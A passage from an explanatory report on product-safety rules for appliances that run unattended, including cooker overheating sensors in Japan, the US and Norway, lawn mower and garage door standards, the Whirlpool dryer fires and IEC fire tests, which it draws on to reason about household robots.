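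The pillows drew other objections besides lack of supervision. A consumer poster, Just One Norfolk's *Baby Self-Feeding Pillows*, warns that using a pillow as intended could cause serious harm or death even with a carer supervising. CPSC objects in its warning that the pillow holds the bottle in place so that the baby can't pull away. But OPSS's *Prop Baby Self-Feeding Products*, an official risk summary added in February 2026, rates the hazard as serious because the design allows feeding with reduced or no supervision.

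Whether owners will watch a household robot therefore depends largely on what the maker sells it to do. A robot that chops vegetables beside its owner could reasonably come with an instruction to stay nearby, although some owners will wander off. If the maker advertises a robot that has dinner ready when the owner gets home, the same instruction contradicts the reason for buying it. Unlike a baby, the robot might be able to notice trouble and act, but then the kitchen's safety depends on how well it does so, and a warning label adds very little.

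## Did automatic shutoffs on cookers reduce fires?

Warnings do prevent some accidents. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of Safety Alerts in Mitigating Accidents from Consumer Product*, Saito and Kawamura (2025) estimated that Japanese alerts about dirty microwave ovens made accidents with the ovens about 5% to 13% less likely. They considered this reduction worthwhile, but small compared with the effect of safer product design.

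Japan, Norway and the United States have all set requirements for cooker protection that works without the cook having to act. Japan's requirement is the oldest and has the most useful record. In the ten years after Japan required a heat sensor on every burner of most new gas stoves, gas stove fires fell by more than half.

### A thermometer under the pan

The research behind the American requirement began with tests by NIST and CPSC from 1995 to 1997. Staff looked for a signal that would appear early enough to prevent a fire but not during ordinary cooking. Smoke detectors were poorly suited to this because they gave false alarms and late ones. Gases above the pan could give earlier warning, but moving air can carry them away.

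The temperature of the pan's underside worked better. *Contractor Report on Development and Testing of a Temperature-Sensing Control System* (Ray and Trotta, 2012), a staff memo to CPSC's commissioners, describes it as a reliable indicator that food is about to ignite. People normally boil and fry at under 200°C, far below the temperature a pan reaches when food is about to ignite.

In 1997 CPSC staff built a prototype for an electric coil range, with a temperature sensor touching the bottom of the pan. It prevented ignition, but some dishes took longer to cook. Two years later CPSC hired a contractor, Energy International, to build a version for gas. That one also prevented ignition and hardly affected cooking.

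### Sixteen votes to six

In August 1999 CPSC staff asked the bodies that write the American standards for gas and electric ranges to start work on a requirement. The staff wanted a performance test that a manufacturer could pass with any technology, rather than a rule prescribing the sensor they had built.

Opponents objected that a sensor under a pan has to survive years of heat, knocks and spilled food, that limiting the temperature might spoil the cooking, and that some range fires don't start in a pan. Some preferred giving consumers better information. Ray and Trotta consider these concerns valid but see most of the technical ones as ordinary engineering problems.

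CPSC and the Association of Home Appliance Manufacturers (AHAM), the industry's trade body, then jointly funded a feasibility study by the consultants Arthur D. Little. The consultants concluded that a sensor touching the pan was promising but would need two to three years of development to become durable and reliable enough. It would not work on a glass-ceramic cooktop, where glass separates the heating element from the pan. Under three later contracts, engineers built systems for glass-ceramic cooktops that prevented ignition, but water took somewhat longer to boil.

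In 2002, UL's panel for electric ranges voted 16 to 6 against changing the standard before ranges with temperature-limiting controls were on sale. Manufacturers had little reason to sell a more expensive range that might boil water more slowly unless their competitors had to do the same, and the panel would not require the controls until someone was selling a range with them. Ten years later, no range on the American market had such a control built in. Japanese manufacturers had been selling gas stoves with them since at least 1998, when CPSC staff bought one.

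European manufacturers had no more success with smooth cooktops. In 2008–2009 a consortium tested an induction top, which heats the pan through a magnetic field, and a glass-ceramic top with a limit of 370°C. According to AHAM's summary, the food cooked poorly and the protection was inadequate with warped pans. A warped pan touches the glass in only a few places, so a sensor below the glass presumably can't measure its temperature accurately. The European standards group concluded that it could not change its standard.

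CPSC's next contractor, Primaira, dealt with many of the objections in 2010–2011. It built controls that kept the pan below 371°C on a coil, a gas burner and a glass-ceramic top. The software distinguished a pan that was heating up from one that was cooling down, so the burner could stay on high more of the time. Water boiled about as fast as without the control. The sensors were sturdier and looked cheaper to make, and the gas version turned the flame down without putting it out, so it didn't need relighting. But Primaira tested its own prototypes, and CPSC staff wanted further tests to validate them. In November 2014, AHAM itself proposed an ignition test to the UL panel.

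### The American test

The test is part of UL 858, the American standard for household electric ranges. It is simple:

1. The tester puts a cast-iron pan on the coil and covers the bottom with canola oil to a depth of about 3 mm.
2. The tester turns the coil to its highest setting and leaves it for 30 minutes.
3. If the oil catches fire, the range fails.

In *Comments on November 21, 2014 Preliminary Review Topic*, Trotta (2015) gave CPSC staff's reasons for supporting this design. A maximum oil temperature would be hard to check because the tester would have to hold a probe at exactly the right height in a very shallow pool of oil. The shallow pool is useful because deeper oil takes longer to ignite and might not do so within the half-hour. The proposal specified thin aluminium pans, but CPSC staff preferred cast iron, which sits more firmly on the coil and absorbs more of its heat. The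 2017 revision of the standard adopted cast iron.

The same revision added an alternative test that uses no oil. The tester heats a dry cast-iron pan on the highest setting for 30 minutes, and the range passes if the pan's average temperature never exceeds 385°C. In CPSC's earlier tests, the coolest pan underside at ignition was 386°C, only 1°C above that limit, although the two measurements aren't strictly comparable. Sugar caught fire at about 300°C, so a range could pass this test and still get hot enough to ignite sugar.

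Trotta also asked for a circuit that would switch off the element, or warn the user, if the sensor failed. Without one, a cook can't tell that the sensor has stopped working until it is needed.

The test applies only to electric coils. Gas ranges have a separate American standard, ANSI Z21.1. UL 858 also covers glass-ceramic tops, but AHAM left them out of its proposal, probably because engineers had had trouble with slow boiling and warped pans. Primaira had already shown with a working prototype that the technology was possible. CPSC staff welcomed the proposal as a first step.

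*Investigation of Residential Cooktop Ignition Prevention Technologies* (Hamins, Kim and Bundy, 2018) describes more than 100 experiments at NIST on products already on sale. The products were an American coil range, an add-on metal plate for coils and four propane cooktops sold in Asia, tested with aluminium, cast iron and stainless steel pans. The American range had a bimetal switch, which opens the circuit at a set temperature, about 4 cm below the coil. Because the switch doesn't touch the pan, it detects overheating indirectly, from the heat around the element. Some products were more reliable than others at preventing ignition and keeping the pan below the UL limit, but Hamins and colleagues concluded that the technology can work on both gas and electric cooktops. They also warned that a cooktop designed to pass one country's test may fail another's.

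### Japan's unprotected burners

Japanese manufacturers first put overheating sensors on gas stoves in 1991. *家庭用製品の安全技術の社会実装に関する事例研究* (和泉 [Izumi], 2017), a case study of how the technology spread, explains the mechanism. A small metal cylinder containing a temperature sensor sticks up through the middle of the burner. The pan's weight pushes it down, so the sensor stays pressed against the pan's underside. When the underside reaches about 250°C, the stove's electronics close a valve to stop the gas, well before frying oil would ignite.

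In August 2005 the industry agreed to put this sensor on at least one burner of every stove with two or more. By about 2007 more than 60% of household gas stoves had a protected burner. The number of fires caused by gas stoves barely changed, from 5,713 in 2005 to 5,627 in 2006 and 5,704 in 2007.

Three years is a short record, and many of those stoves had probably been in kitchens for some time before 2005. In 2013 the Tokyo Fire Department recorded 109 frying-oil fires on gas stoves, 64 of them on stoves where at least one burner had a sensor. In 62 of those 64, the cook had been using a burner without one.

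Izumi doesn't explain why people fried on the burner without a sensor. Some must have done so by chance, since a cook who pays no attention to the sensor on a two-burner stove will use the unprotected burner half the time. Others may have avoided the protected burner because it cut out when they wanted high heat. Either way, the sensor gives much less protection than its sales figures suggest, because people can bypass it by moving the pan to the other burner.

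The Japanese government closed this gap in 2008 by requiring a sensor on every burner of two-burner gas stoves sold from 1 October, although shops had a year to sell their old stock. Simple single-burner tabletop stoves were exempt. The sensor had to act before the temperature reached 300°C, fail safe and be hard to modify. Manufacturers had begun making such stoves that April under the name "Si sensor". The Japan LP Gas Association lists two further functions: a device that stops the gas if the flame goes out, for instance when a pot boils over, and a timer for flames that people forget.

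### Norway put its rule in the wiring standard

Norway took a different approach, regulating the installation of cookers, which avoids the argument over how to build a safer cooktop. Ray and Trotta report that ranges sold there follow the ordinary European product standard. But in 2010 the Norwegian Electrotechnical Commission added a clause to NEK 400, its standard for electrical installations. The clause requires installers to arrange protection that disconnects the cooker's power supply "if there is danger of overheating".

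Because the clause concerns the supply, it covers coil, glass-ceramic and induction tops, which is an advantage over the American test. Oil fires happen on induction tops too. NITE's *Prevention of product accidents due to IH stoves (electromagnetic cookers)* (2009) counted 18 frying-oil fires among 59 induction-stove accidents in Japan over five years. However, the clause sets no temperature and leaves the choice of device open.

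The usual device is a stove guard, which has a heat sensor on the wall or hood above the hob and a switch in the power supply. EN 50615, the European standard for these add-on devices, covers both those that prevent fires and those that put them out. A sensor above the hob doesn't depend on a flat pan or clean contact, but it measures the pan's temperature only indirectly and has to distinguish a searing steak from oil about to ignite.

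Hamins and colleagues mention other add-on devices that cut the power without measuring the pan, either when a motion sensor detects no cook, when a set time runs out or when a smoke alarm sounds. If the cook leaves the kitchen, a motion sensor could turn off a pot that is simmering harmlessly. It could also leave the power on while the cook stands in the kitchen with their back to the stove.

Comparing all Norwegian cooking fires before and after 2010 would be a weak test of the rule, because most homes kept their existing wiring for years afterwards. A comparison of similar homes with and without guards would be more informative.

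### What the devices miss

| | United States | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookers covered | Electric coils | Gas stoves with two or more burners | Electric cookers of all types |
| What the device senses | Maker's choice, such as heat below the coil | Temperature of the pan's underside | Installer's choice, usually heat above the hob |
| When it must act | Before thin oil ignites, or by 385°C in a dry pan | Before 300°C, in practice at about 250°C | When there is danger of overheating |
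| What it does | Cuts or limits the power | Shuts off the gas | Disconnects the power |
| When a home gets it | When the range is replaced | When the stove is replaced | When the wiring is installed |

Slow replacement of old cookers is a problem for all three rules. In *消費生活用製品の安全技術実装による費用と便益比較*, a cost-benefit study from NITE, 高橋 (Takahashi) estimates that among Japanese households with a two-burner gas stove, the share with sensors on every burner rose by about ten percentage points a year and passed half only in 2013. NITE's *ガスこんろから目を離さずに！* reported in 2018, ten years after the rule took effect, that old stoves were still causing accidents, including serious ones.

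A low temperature limit, like Japan's, keeps oil well below its ignition point but is more likely to interrupt someone who is stir-frying or searing meat. The higher American limit interferes less with cooking but leaves less time before the oil catches fire.

Dirt can also keep the shutoff from working. When oil caught fire on protected burners in Japan, investigators blamed a dirty pan bottom in some cases and too little oil in others. Both can stop the sensor from reading the temperature properly. NITE's *冬の“もふもふ”接近注意報！* (2026), a public warning about gas stoves, adds that food boiling over onto the sensor has the same effect. A household that never wipes its stove may therefore lose the protection without knowing it.

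A sensor under the pan also cannot prevent fires that start elsewhere. NITE received reports of 152 gas-stove accidents in 2020–2024, including 111 fires, and seven people died. Misuse or carelessness caused about half of the accidents. The most common type was leaving or forgetting a flame (17 cases), followed by setting fire to something near the stove (13). In eight cases somebody lit a burner or grill by mistake, and in four a person's clothes caught fire. In one of the forgotten-flame cases, a woman in her eighties did not turn off the grill, a small compartment below the burners. Old grease inside it ignited, and the fire spread to flammable material she had laid under the stove.

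Some of these accidents happen when nobody is cooking. The Japan Times (2024) reported that NITE counted 54 house fires caused by indoor pets between fiscal 2013 and 2022. In 26 of them, the pet had switched on a gas or induction stove, usually by pressing a button while the owner was out.

In July 2022, for example, a dog's owner went out and left it in an office with a gas stove. A plastic container of dog food stood between the two burners. The dog apparently pressed the stove's button, and the flame set fire to things nearby. There was no pan to overheat, so a pan sensor had nothing to measure. NITE advises closing the gas valve, locking the buttons if the stove has a lock, and keeping anything that interests the pet away from the stove.

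Fewer than three such fires a year hardly affect the national total in a country with more than 50 million households. But they show that "never leave cooking unattended" doesn't cover every way a stove can end up running alone, since the dog's owner had not left any cooking.

### How much of Japan's fall did the sensors cause?

Using Takahashi's estimates, we can compare the spread of the sensors with the number of gas-stove fires inside buildings.

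| Year | Two-burner owners with sensors on every burner | Gas-stove fires |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Before the rule | 5,548 |
| 2008 | 0.4% | 5,056 |
| 2009 | 10.7% | 4,615 |
| 2012 | 41.1% | 3,414 |
| 2015 | 68.4% | 3,006 |
| 2018 | 94.4% | 2,420 |

Fires fell by 56% as the sensors reached nearly every owner, but the sensors don't explain the early years so well. Fires fell by 9% in 2008, when almost nobody had the new stoves. By 2009 fires were down by 17%, although only 11% of owners had sensors on every burner. Even if those owners had previously had fires at the same rate as everyone else and now had none, that would explain only an 11% fall.

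So something else was also reducing fires. Takahashi suggests smoke alarms, which Japan was making compulsory in homes during these years. Mobile phones are another possibility, since a faster call to the fire service can stop an incident from growing enough to count as a fire. A switch to induction cookers is less likely, because although they were spreading, the number of gas stoves in use did not drop suddenly when the rule came in.

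The Tokyo figures are much better evidence about the sensors themselves. By 2013, about half of the country's owners of two-burner stoves had a sensor on every burner. If the sensors had made no difference and Tokyo was like the rest of the country, those households would have had about 50 of the 109 frying-oil fires. They had two at most, because only two of the fires started on a burner with a sensor. The comparison also doesn't depend on which burner people prefer for frying, because every burner on these households' stoves had a sensor.

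People who had recently bought a stove may have been more careful than the rest, or may have fried less, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because they would have to be about 25 times safer. NITE's records also suggest that the sensor works. Of 91 gas-stove accidents in fiscal 2010–2014 in which frying oil overheated and caught fire, 82 involved burners without a sensor, six involved burners with one, and three involved burners of unknown type. On this evidence, the sensor prevents the great majority of frying-oil fires on the burners that have it.

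How much the rule reduced the national total is less certain, but two rough calculations give a range. In fiscal 2004–2008, before the rule, frying-oil fires made up about half of the gas-stove accidents that NITE recorded (788 of 1,585). If sensors stop nearly all of these fires, and 94% of owners had them by 2018, they would have reduced gas-stove fires by about 47%, which is about four-fifths of the actual fall.

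The other calculation assumes that, without the sensors, gas-stove fires would have fallen at the same rate as reported fires of all kinds in Japan, which fell by about 30% between 2007 and 2018. There would then have been about 3,900 gas-stove fires in 2018, but there were 2,420. On that basis, the sensors account for a little under half of the fall in gas-stove fires. The true figure is probably between the two estimates. Either way, the effect is several times larger than the 5% to 13% that Saito and Kawamura found for warnings about microwaves.

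The exact share affects whether the rule was worth its cost. Takahashi compares 2005–2007 with 2016–2018. A basic two-burner stove rose in price by about 4,700 yen, or 14.4 billion yen a year across all the stoves sold. Takahashi puts the benefits at 26.3 billion yen a year: 7.7 billion from less property damage, 8.2 billion from fewer deaths and injuries, and 10.4 billion from fewer fire and ambulance callouts. Estimated deaths fell from about 62 a year to 36.

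That gives a net benefit of 11.9 billion yen a year, but only if the sensors caused the entire fall in fires. The rule breaks even if they caused 55% of it, which is within the range above. The callout savings are also doubtful. They assume 3.39 million yen for each fire, which is one city's worst-case estimate for a building fire, and a fire service doesn't save that full amount when it attends fewer fires. Without the callout savings, the sensors would need to have caused about 90% of the fall for the rule to break even. The evidence that the sensors prevent fires is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they saved Japan money, although the sensors may get cheaper and Takahashi expects the benefits to grow as the last old stoves disappear.

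The number of accidents reported to NITE fell even faster than the number of fires, from 1,585 in fiscal 2004–2008 to 395 in fiscal 2012–2016 and 152 in 2020–2024. The size of the fall is unreliable because the counts depend on which accidents people report. Between 2020 and 2024, the number stayed at around 30 a year. Once nearly every stove has a sensor, fitting sensors to the rest can't do much to reduce the remaining accidents.

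American fire figures up to 2021 are too early to show whether the coil test reduced fires. Hamins and colleagues cite a rate of reported fires 2.6 times as high for electric ranges as for gas in 2010–2014. The ratio was 2.4 in 2017–2021. By then, few coil ranges in American kitchens can have been new enough to have the control, and the electric total also includes glass-ceramic tops, which don't have to pass the test. If the control works as well in homes as the Japanese sensor does, the fire rate for coil ranges should fall as owners replace old ones, while the rate for glass-ceramic tops should change less.

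## On what conditions were other household machines allowed to run alone?

People could always leave a cooker running unattended, and automatic shutoffs came decades later. Regulators have treated some other household machines differently. In the United States, the blade of a walk-behind lawn mower must stop when the user lets go of the handle, but a garage door may close by itself with nobody home. Robotic mowers run without an operator. People often leave tumble dryers running while they sleep, although fire services advise against it.

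### A mower that stops when its user lets go

In the late 1970s, the blades of power mowers injured about 77,000 Americans a year. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Walk-Behind Power Lawn Mowers* (2015), a rule first issued in 1979, estimates that the injuries included 7,300 finger amputations and 2,600 toe amputations a year. Some people touched the blade by accident. Others were working near it and wrongly believed their hand or foot would stay clear.

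The rule's requirements for controls apply to mowers made after June 1982. The blade may turn only while the user holds a control, and it must stop within three seconds of release. Restarting it takes a second, separate action, so knocking the control can't set the blade spinning. LSU AgCenter's *Lawnmower Safety Standards* describes the control as a bar or lever on the handle. On cheaper mowers, releasing it stops the engine as well as the blade. On more expensive ones, a clutch stops the blade while the engine keeps running. The three-second limit is meant to ensure the blade has stopped before the user can walk round to it.

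The mower therefore can't run unattended, but it detects only the user's hand and can't tell whether the user is paying attention. A train's dead-man pedal has the same weakness, but it matters less on a mower, because even a distracted user can't reach the blade with a hand while holding the handle. A foot could still reach the blade, so the rule also requires shields, which testers check with a foot-shaped probe. The bar gives less protection to a child who runs up to the mower, because the user has to see the child and let go.

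CPSC expected the two main parts of the rule to have these effects:

| | Foot shields | Blade control |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries prevented per year | 13,000 | 46,500 |
| Extra cost per mower | $4 | $31 |
| Extra cost to buyers per year | $22 million | $167 million |
| Injury costs saved per year | $46 million | $165 million |

By these figures, the rule would prevent about 77% of blade injuries. The savings from the blade control only match its cost, but they leave out pain and suffering, which is a large omission for a rule meant to prevent amputations. The figures are also 1979 forecasts, not counts of injuries after the mowers changed.

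The forecast for the blade control depended on users not disabling it. CPSC worried that people would disable it if they had to pull a starter cord every time they let go of the handle, so it required a powered restart on any mower whose control stopped the engine. In 1981 Congress made CPSC relax this requirement. A mower could keep its cord if the starter was within 24 inches (61 cm) of the top of the handle, or if a foot shield went all the way around. Both alternatives are cheaper, but the user still has to pull the cord, so the 46,500 figure may be too high for the cheapest mowers. A household robot that stopped whenever its owner left the room would give the owner a similar reason to disable the control.

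CPSC also considered requiring a blade that was harmless to touch, but rejected this and several other alternatives as either unfeasible or less effective. Because the blade was still dangerous and the mower had no sensor to stop it in time, a person had to stay at the handle.

### A garage door that may close by itself

According to CPSC (1991), closing automatic garage doors trapped and killed at least 46 American children aged 2 to 14 between March 1982 and December 1990, or about five a year. The person who had pressed the button could easily have been looking elsewhere or driving away.

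Congress responded in 1990 by making parts of a voluntary standard, UL 325, compulsory for new garage door openers from 1991. A closing door must reverse within two seconds of touching a block two inches (5 cm) high on the floor. If the door has not closed fully within 30 seconds, it must open again. People must also be able to detach the door from the motor by hand, usually with a red handle that hangs from the opener.

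Congress also told CPSC to add protection for openers made from 1993 on. This is usually an electric eye, a beam of light across the doorway that makes the door reverse if something blocks it. Manufacturers can instead fit a sensor along the door's edge. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2018) requires edge sensors to respond to a force of no more than 15 pounds (67 newtons) and to withstand 30,000 operations.

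A garage door's electric eye and reversing mechanism protect against each other's failures. A child lying below the beam may not block it, but the door should reverse on contact. If the motor is badly adjusted and pushes too hard before reversing, the beam may stop the door before it reaches the child.

A garage door that closes on a child has to reopen, because a door that stopped could keep the child pinned. Reopening requires a working motor, so cutting the power is not a reliable way to make the door safe. The manual release lets someone open the door if the motor can't. A robot gripping a person's arm would need a similar release.

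DASMA, the trade association for American garage-door manufacturers, says the safety standard UL 325 has allowed unattended closing since 2009 and the federal rule now has the same requirements. The opener needs a second safeguard, such as an electric eye, and must sound an alarm and flash a light for five seconds before the door moves. Unattended closing is allowed only for sectional doors, which have hinged panels that run along a track. One-piece doors swing through a wider space, which is presumably harder for a sensor to cover.

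CPSC's 2018 revision extended these conditions to add-on garage door controllers, including those that connect to the internet. The owner has to enable unattended closing deliberately. Anyone in the garage can cancel a closing during the alarm by pressing an ordinary door control. If the alarms are separate from the controller and the opener, the controller must check that both alarms work before it moves the door.

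The revision also limits how many times the system may try to close the door. If a safeguard reverses the door, the system may try once more. After a second failure, it must suspend unattended closing until someone uses a wall button, remote or keypad. Pressing the button in the app again is not enough. This limit is crude, but the opener doesn't need to identify what is in the way. A robot that twice failed to pick up a glass could follow the same rule, although a second attempt might already be too many with a pan of oil.

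The number of lives the safeguards have saved is uncertain. When CPSC revised the rule in 2018, it gave no count of deaths since 1993 and said only that the latest changes were likely to make entrapment less common. The main reason to let the door close alone is therefore that it still has time to reverse after touching a person, before it causes serious injury. A sensor that reacts to contact with a mower blade would be too late to prevent such an injury.

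### A mower with nobody at the handle

A robotic mower has to detect a person before the blade reaches them. The IEC published its first standard for these machines in 2012, revised it in 2017 and amended it in 2020 and 2021. The standard covers four kinds of sensor, which detect when the mower lifts, tilts, rolls over or meets an obstruction. These sensors replace the bar that an operator has to hold on a walk-behind mower. Lifting matters because it exposes the blade. The obstruction sensor detects contact with the mower's body while the blade is still some distance away.

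The standard also covers the time the blade takes to stop, a manual stop, the restart procedure and the boundary of the mower's permitted working area. Testers check whether the mower throws objects and whether a foot can get under its edge. IEC added a probe representing a standing child's foot in 2017, and the 2021 version also has one for a kneeling child. This is a sensible change from the walk-behind rule, because when no adult is holding the handle, the person closest to the mower may well be a child.

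Protection against some dangers still depends on people reading warnings. The standard includes warnings to keep a safe distance, not to ride on the mower, and to operate or remove a disabling device before lifting it. Riding on the mower is a reasonably foreseeable misuse, and children too young to read the warning are among the people most likely to try it.

The rules were under revision again in IEC's draft standard *Electric motor-operated hand-held tools, transportable tools and lawn and garden machinery* (2026), which would move robotic mowers from the household appliance series to the one for power tools and garden machinery. The draft would cover batteries of up to 250 volts, compared with 75 volts now, and hazards to everyone who encounters the mower. It also classes battery packs as "unattended energy sources" and assesses their fire risk on that basis. Household robots will need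 a similar assessment, because even a robot that does chores only while its owner watches has to charge, and most owners will probably leave it charging overnight.

The sensors protect people better than they protect wildlife. Hedgehogs feed at night and curl up when threatened instead of running away, and a probe shaped like a child's foot does not represent a small animal lying in the grass. Some German cities, including Cologne, have therefore banned robotic mowers from running at night. Unlike a sensor, a night ban keeps the machine and its likely victim apart by scheduling. An owner could do the same indoors by letting a robot work only when the children are out.

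The IEC standard for robotic mowers shows that engineers and regulators were willing to let a mower run without a person at the handle once it could detect danger and stop its own blade. The standard sets tests and does not report injuries, so it is not evidence of how often these mowers hurt people.

### The dryer that owners had to watch

Garage doors and robotic mowers may run alone because their protective controls work without a user and can put the machine in a safe state, which is off for the mower and open for the door. Dorset & Wiltshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Tumble dryers and washing machines* tells people never to leave a tumble dryer unattended or running overnight, although the same reasoning would suggest that it is safe to leave. A dryer has thermostats and cut-outs, and it seems harmless when off.

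The best-known British case involved more than five million dryers made between April 2004 and September 2015 under brands including Hotpoint and Indesit. According to a review by BEIS, the UK business department at the time, lint could build up around the seal at the back of the drum, and a clump could then fall onto the heater and catch fire. The American company Whirlpool, which had taken over Indesit in 2014, identified the problem in early 2015.

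According to OPSS's *Whirlpool Tumble Dryers Review*, Whirlpool notified Peterborough City Council, which advised it on product safety, in August 2015. The council rated the risk as low and agreed that Whirlpool could modify the dryers instead of recalling them. Owners waiting for an engineer could keep using their dryers, but were told they must "not leave your dryer unattended during operation", according to the wording an MP later read out in Parliament.

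London Fire Brigade thought this was dangerous. In February 2016 it wrote to Whirlpool asking the company to tell owners to unplug the dryers, according to the brigade's *Total Recalls* (2017). Whirlpool did not change its advice.

On 19 August 2016, a woman in an 18-storey block in Shepherd's Bush, west London, was in her kitchen with her dryer running when she smelled burning. She had followed Whirlpool's advice exactly, but the dryer had caught fire mid-cycle. Parallel Parliament's *Whirlpool* (2017), a record of a parliamentary debate, describes the fire spreading through the block. It took 120 firefighters to put it out, and 100 families had to leave their homes. Eight months later, five flats were still uninhabitable.

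Even then, the advice did not change for another six months. In December 2016 the consumer group Which? sought a judicial review of Peterborough's handling of the case. The council served a formal notice on Whirlpool in January 2017, and in February the company told owners to unplug their dryers until an engineer had modified them. Fortune's *Whirlpool admits its tumble dryers are a fire risk* (2017) also links the change in advice to the threat of legal action.

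### Why watching did not help

The legal threat explains when the advice changed, but the advice needed to change because a person watching the dryer could do very little. Someone frying food can see smoke and turn down the burner before the oil ignites. In a dryer, lint burns inside a closed cabinet, so the first sign may be a smell from a fire that has already started. Switching the dryer off stops the heater but doesn't put out burning lint or clothes.

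Charlie Pugsley, who led fire investigation at London Fire Brigade, told MPs in October 2017 that "just watching" an appliance "does not mean that you are safe" (Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee, *The safety of electrical goods in the UK*, 2017). He had seen people die or suffer serious injuries because they were close to a fire and tried to escape or rescue someone.

A dryer fire is less dangerous when someone nearby is awake, because they can get out, warn the neighbours and call the fire service. The Shepherd's Bush fire began at about half past four in the afternoon and caused only minor injuries, and Pugsley called it a near miss because it could have been much worse at night. This is a good reason not to run any dryer overnight, but it doesn't justify continuing to use one with a known fault.

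Whirlpool's communications director, Ian Moverley, told the committee that the company's original advice had been correct and proportionate, and that he had kept using his own unmodified dryer after the fire. He also said that nobody had died because of the lint fault.

Moverley had a point about the size of the risk. WiredGov's *Urgent action needed over ongoing risk from faulty electrical goods* (2018) reports that the fault had caused at least 750 fires since 2004. If five million dryers lasted seven or eight years, that is about 20 fires per million household-years, compared with 650 for American ranges and cooktops. The comparison is rough because the counts come from different countries and some dryer fires probably went unreported, but a faulty dryer was almost certainly less likely to start a fire than an ordinary cooker.

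The stricter advice was still right. Cooks can avoid most of the risk of fire by staying at the stove, and they get a meal in return. The dryer's owner could not avoid the risk by staying in the kitchen, but Whirlpool could greatly reduce it with a repair. Whether a household robot needs watching therefore depends on whether the person watching could prevent the harm, as well as on the overall fire rate.

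### What the dryer adds to the conditions

The dryer had automatic controls, but they evidently did not catch this fault in time. A thermostat responds to the temperature where it sits, so a clump of lint can presumably catch fire on the heater before the thermostat gets hot enough to act. Once the lint ignited, switching the dryer off was no longer enough to make it safe. Japan's pan sensors avoid both problems because they measure the temperature of the part that overheats and stop the gas long before the oil can burn.

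A protective control therefore has to detect the particular fault early enough for switching off, opening or stopping to prevent harm. This is hard for a robot that does many chores, because each chore can go wrong in its own way. A sensor that stops the arm when it bumps into someone would not detect a tea towel left on a hot burner.

Protective parts can also cause accidents. At the 2017 hearing, MPs asked about a 2014 fire in Llanrwst, Wales, that killed two people. A coroner had attributed the fire to a Whirlpool dryer, and the MPs linked it to a fault in the door switch, which Whirlpool's lint repair did not address. The switch, which is meant to stop the dryer when someone opens the door, may have started the fire.

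Whirlpool's repair improved the seal and swept lint away so that less built up, rather than adding a better sensor. The BEIS review found Whirlpool's test data insufficient on its own, but concluded from fire reports that modified dryers had fewer fires that broke out of the machine. ITV News' *Whirlpool criticised for trying to 'silence customers' over the fire risks* (2019) reported that Whirlpool had logged 54 dryer fires in recent years, three of them in modified machines. That fits the review's finding, although the share depends on how many modified dryers were in use.

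Getting the dryers in people's homes repaired was harder. In Whirlpool's own research, 19% of respondents had heard of the repair but saw no pressing need to arrange it. Officials posing as customers failed to get the correct safety advice in 89% of their calls in May 2018 and 66% in June. Of 20 second-hand dryers that appeared to have been modified, two lacked a pin meant to stop lint building up.

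Whirlpool finally began a full recall in July 2019, when up to 800,000 faulty dryers may still have been in use. Coventry City Council's *Whirlpool Tumble Dryer Recall* told owners of unmodified machines to unplug them and contact the company. A robot maker might respond faster, because it could disable a dangerous function on every connected robot within hours. But it would first have to notice the fault, and it could not replace a faulty battery or gripper remotely.

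Some machines have to run unattended despite a known risk of fire. Pugsley pointed out that people can't switch off a fridge-freezer at bedtime. Another witness at the hearing said there had been about four fridge-freezer fires a week since 2010. The danger depends largely on whether the casing contains the fire. In one demonstration, a fridge with a plastic back burned so quickly that staff had to stop the test, while one with a metal back burned slowly. Pugsley also described a fire in north London that killed a mother and five children. The smoke alarm had worked, but the flames spread too fast for them to escape.

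## When do safety rules require a person to be present?

Few safety rules for household machines require anyone to stay in the room. The American mower rule comes closest, because it requires the blade to stop when the user lets go. More often, standards writers consider whether someone is likely to be nearby, and require tougher hardware if not.

### A hot wire against the plastic

The 2001 edition of IEC's general appliance standard, as amended in 2004, has one set of fire tests for appliances that people attend and another for appliances they leave running. Both sets focus on the plastic around electrical connections, because a loose or worn connection can get hot enough to ignite the plastic that holds it in place.

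The tester heats a loop of wire to a set temperature and presses its tip against the plastic, normally for 30 seconds. The plastic passes if it doesn't catch fire, or if the flame goes out within 30 seconds after the tester removes the wire.

| | Attended appliances | Unattended appliances |
|---|---|---|
| Most plastic parts | 550°C | 550°C |
| Plastic near connections carrying larger currents | 750°C, above 0.5 amps | Material rated for 850°C, above 0.2 amps, and normally a 750°C test of the part |
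| Plastic near other connections | 650°C | 650°C |
| If the part burns for more than two seconds | No further test | Small-flame test of the parts just above |
| Appliances held in the hand, or kept on by hand or foot | Exempt from the tests near connections | No exemption |

The difference in current matters as much as the difference in temperature. On a 230-volt supply, a 60-watt motor draws about 0.26 amps. At that current, the plastic around the motor's connections has to withstand a wire at 650°C if the appliance is attended, but needs an 850°C rating if it is unattended.

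The small-flame test deals with a fire that has already started. Testers apply a small flame to the parts inside a cylinder 20 mm wide and 50 mm high, directly above the connection. They skip any part behind a barrier that resists the flame. Someone beside the appliance might unplug it at the first smell of burning, but when nobody is there, the materials have to stop the fire from spreading.

The exemption for hand-held appliances presumably rests on the same reasoning, because a person holding a hot, smoking blender will let go of it and switch it off. But if a household robot uses an ordinary hand blender while its owner is at work, the blender is running unattended. Its plastic may have passed only the 550°C test, even if every part of the robot meets the standard for unattended appliances.

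Safety rules normally class an appliance as attended or unattended by its type, so walking away from an attended appliance doesn't change which test it had to pass. The tests cover only fires that begin in the appliance's own parts, so they don't cover a fire that a robot starts by misusing a cooker.

### Charging counts as unattended

For appliances with rechargeable batteries, the IEC applies the unattended tests to the parts connected to the mains during charging, and the attended tests to the rest. This makes sense for a cordless vacuum cleaner, which someone pushes around the house and then leaves on its charger overnight, but less sense for a robot that works alone, because its battery-powered motor circuits also run unattended. Unless a more specific standard overrides this rule, those circuits would get only the attended tests, which are weaker.

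Testers also charge the battery continuously for 168 hours, or a week, to simulate an owner who never unplugs the appliance. They short-circuit the fully charged battery if the user can remove it without a tool and a thin metal bar could bridge its terminals.

The current edition, from 2020, still distinguishes between attended and unattended appliances. IEC amended that edition in October 2025, but made only small changes to these fire tests. The amendment updates references to other standards and specifies that the current through a connection should be measured at the appliance's rated voltage, but it does not change the test temperatures.

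### After a power cut

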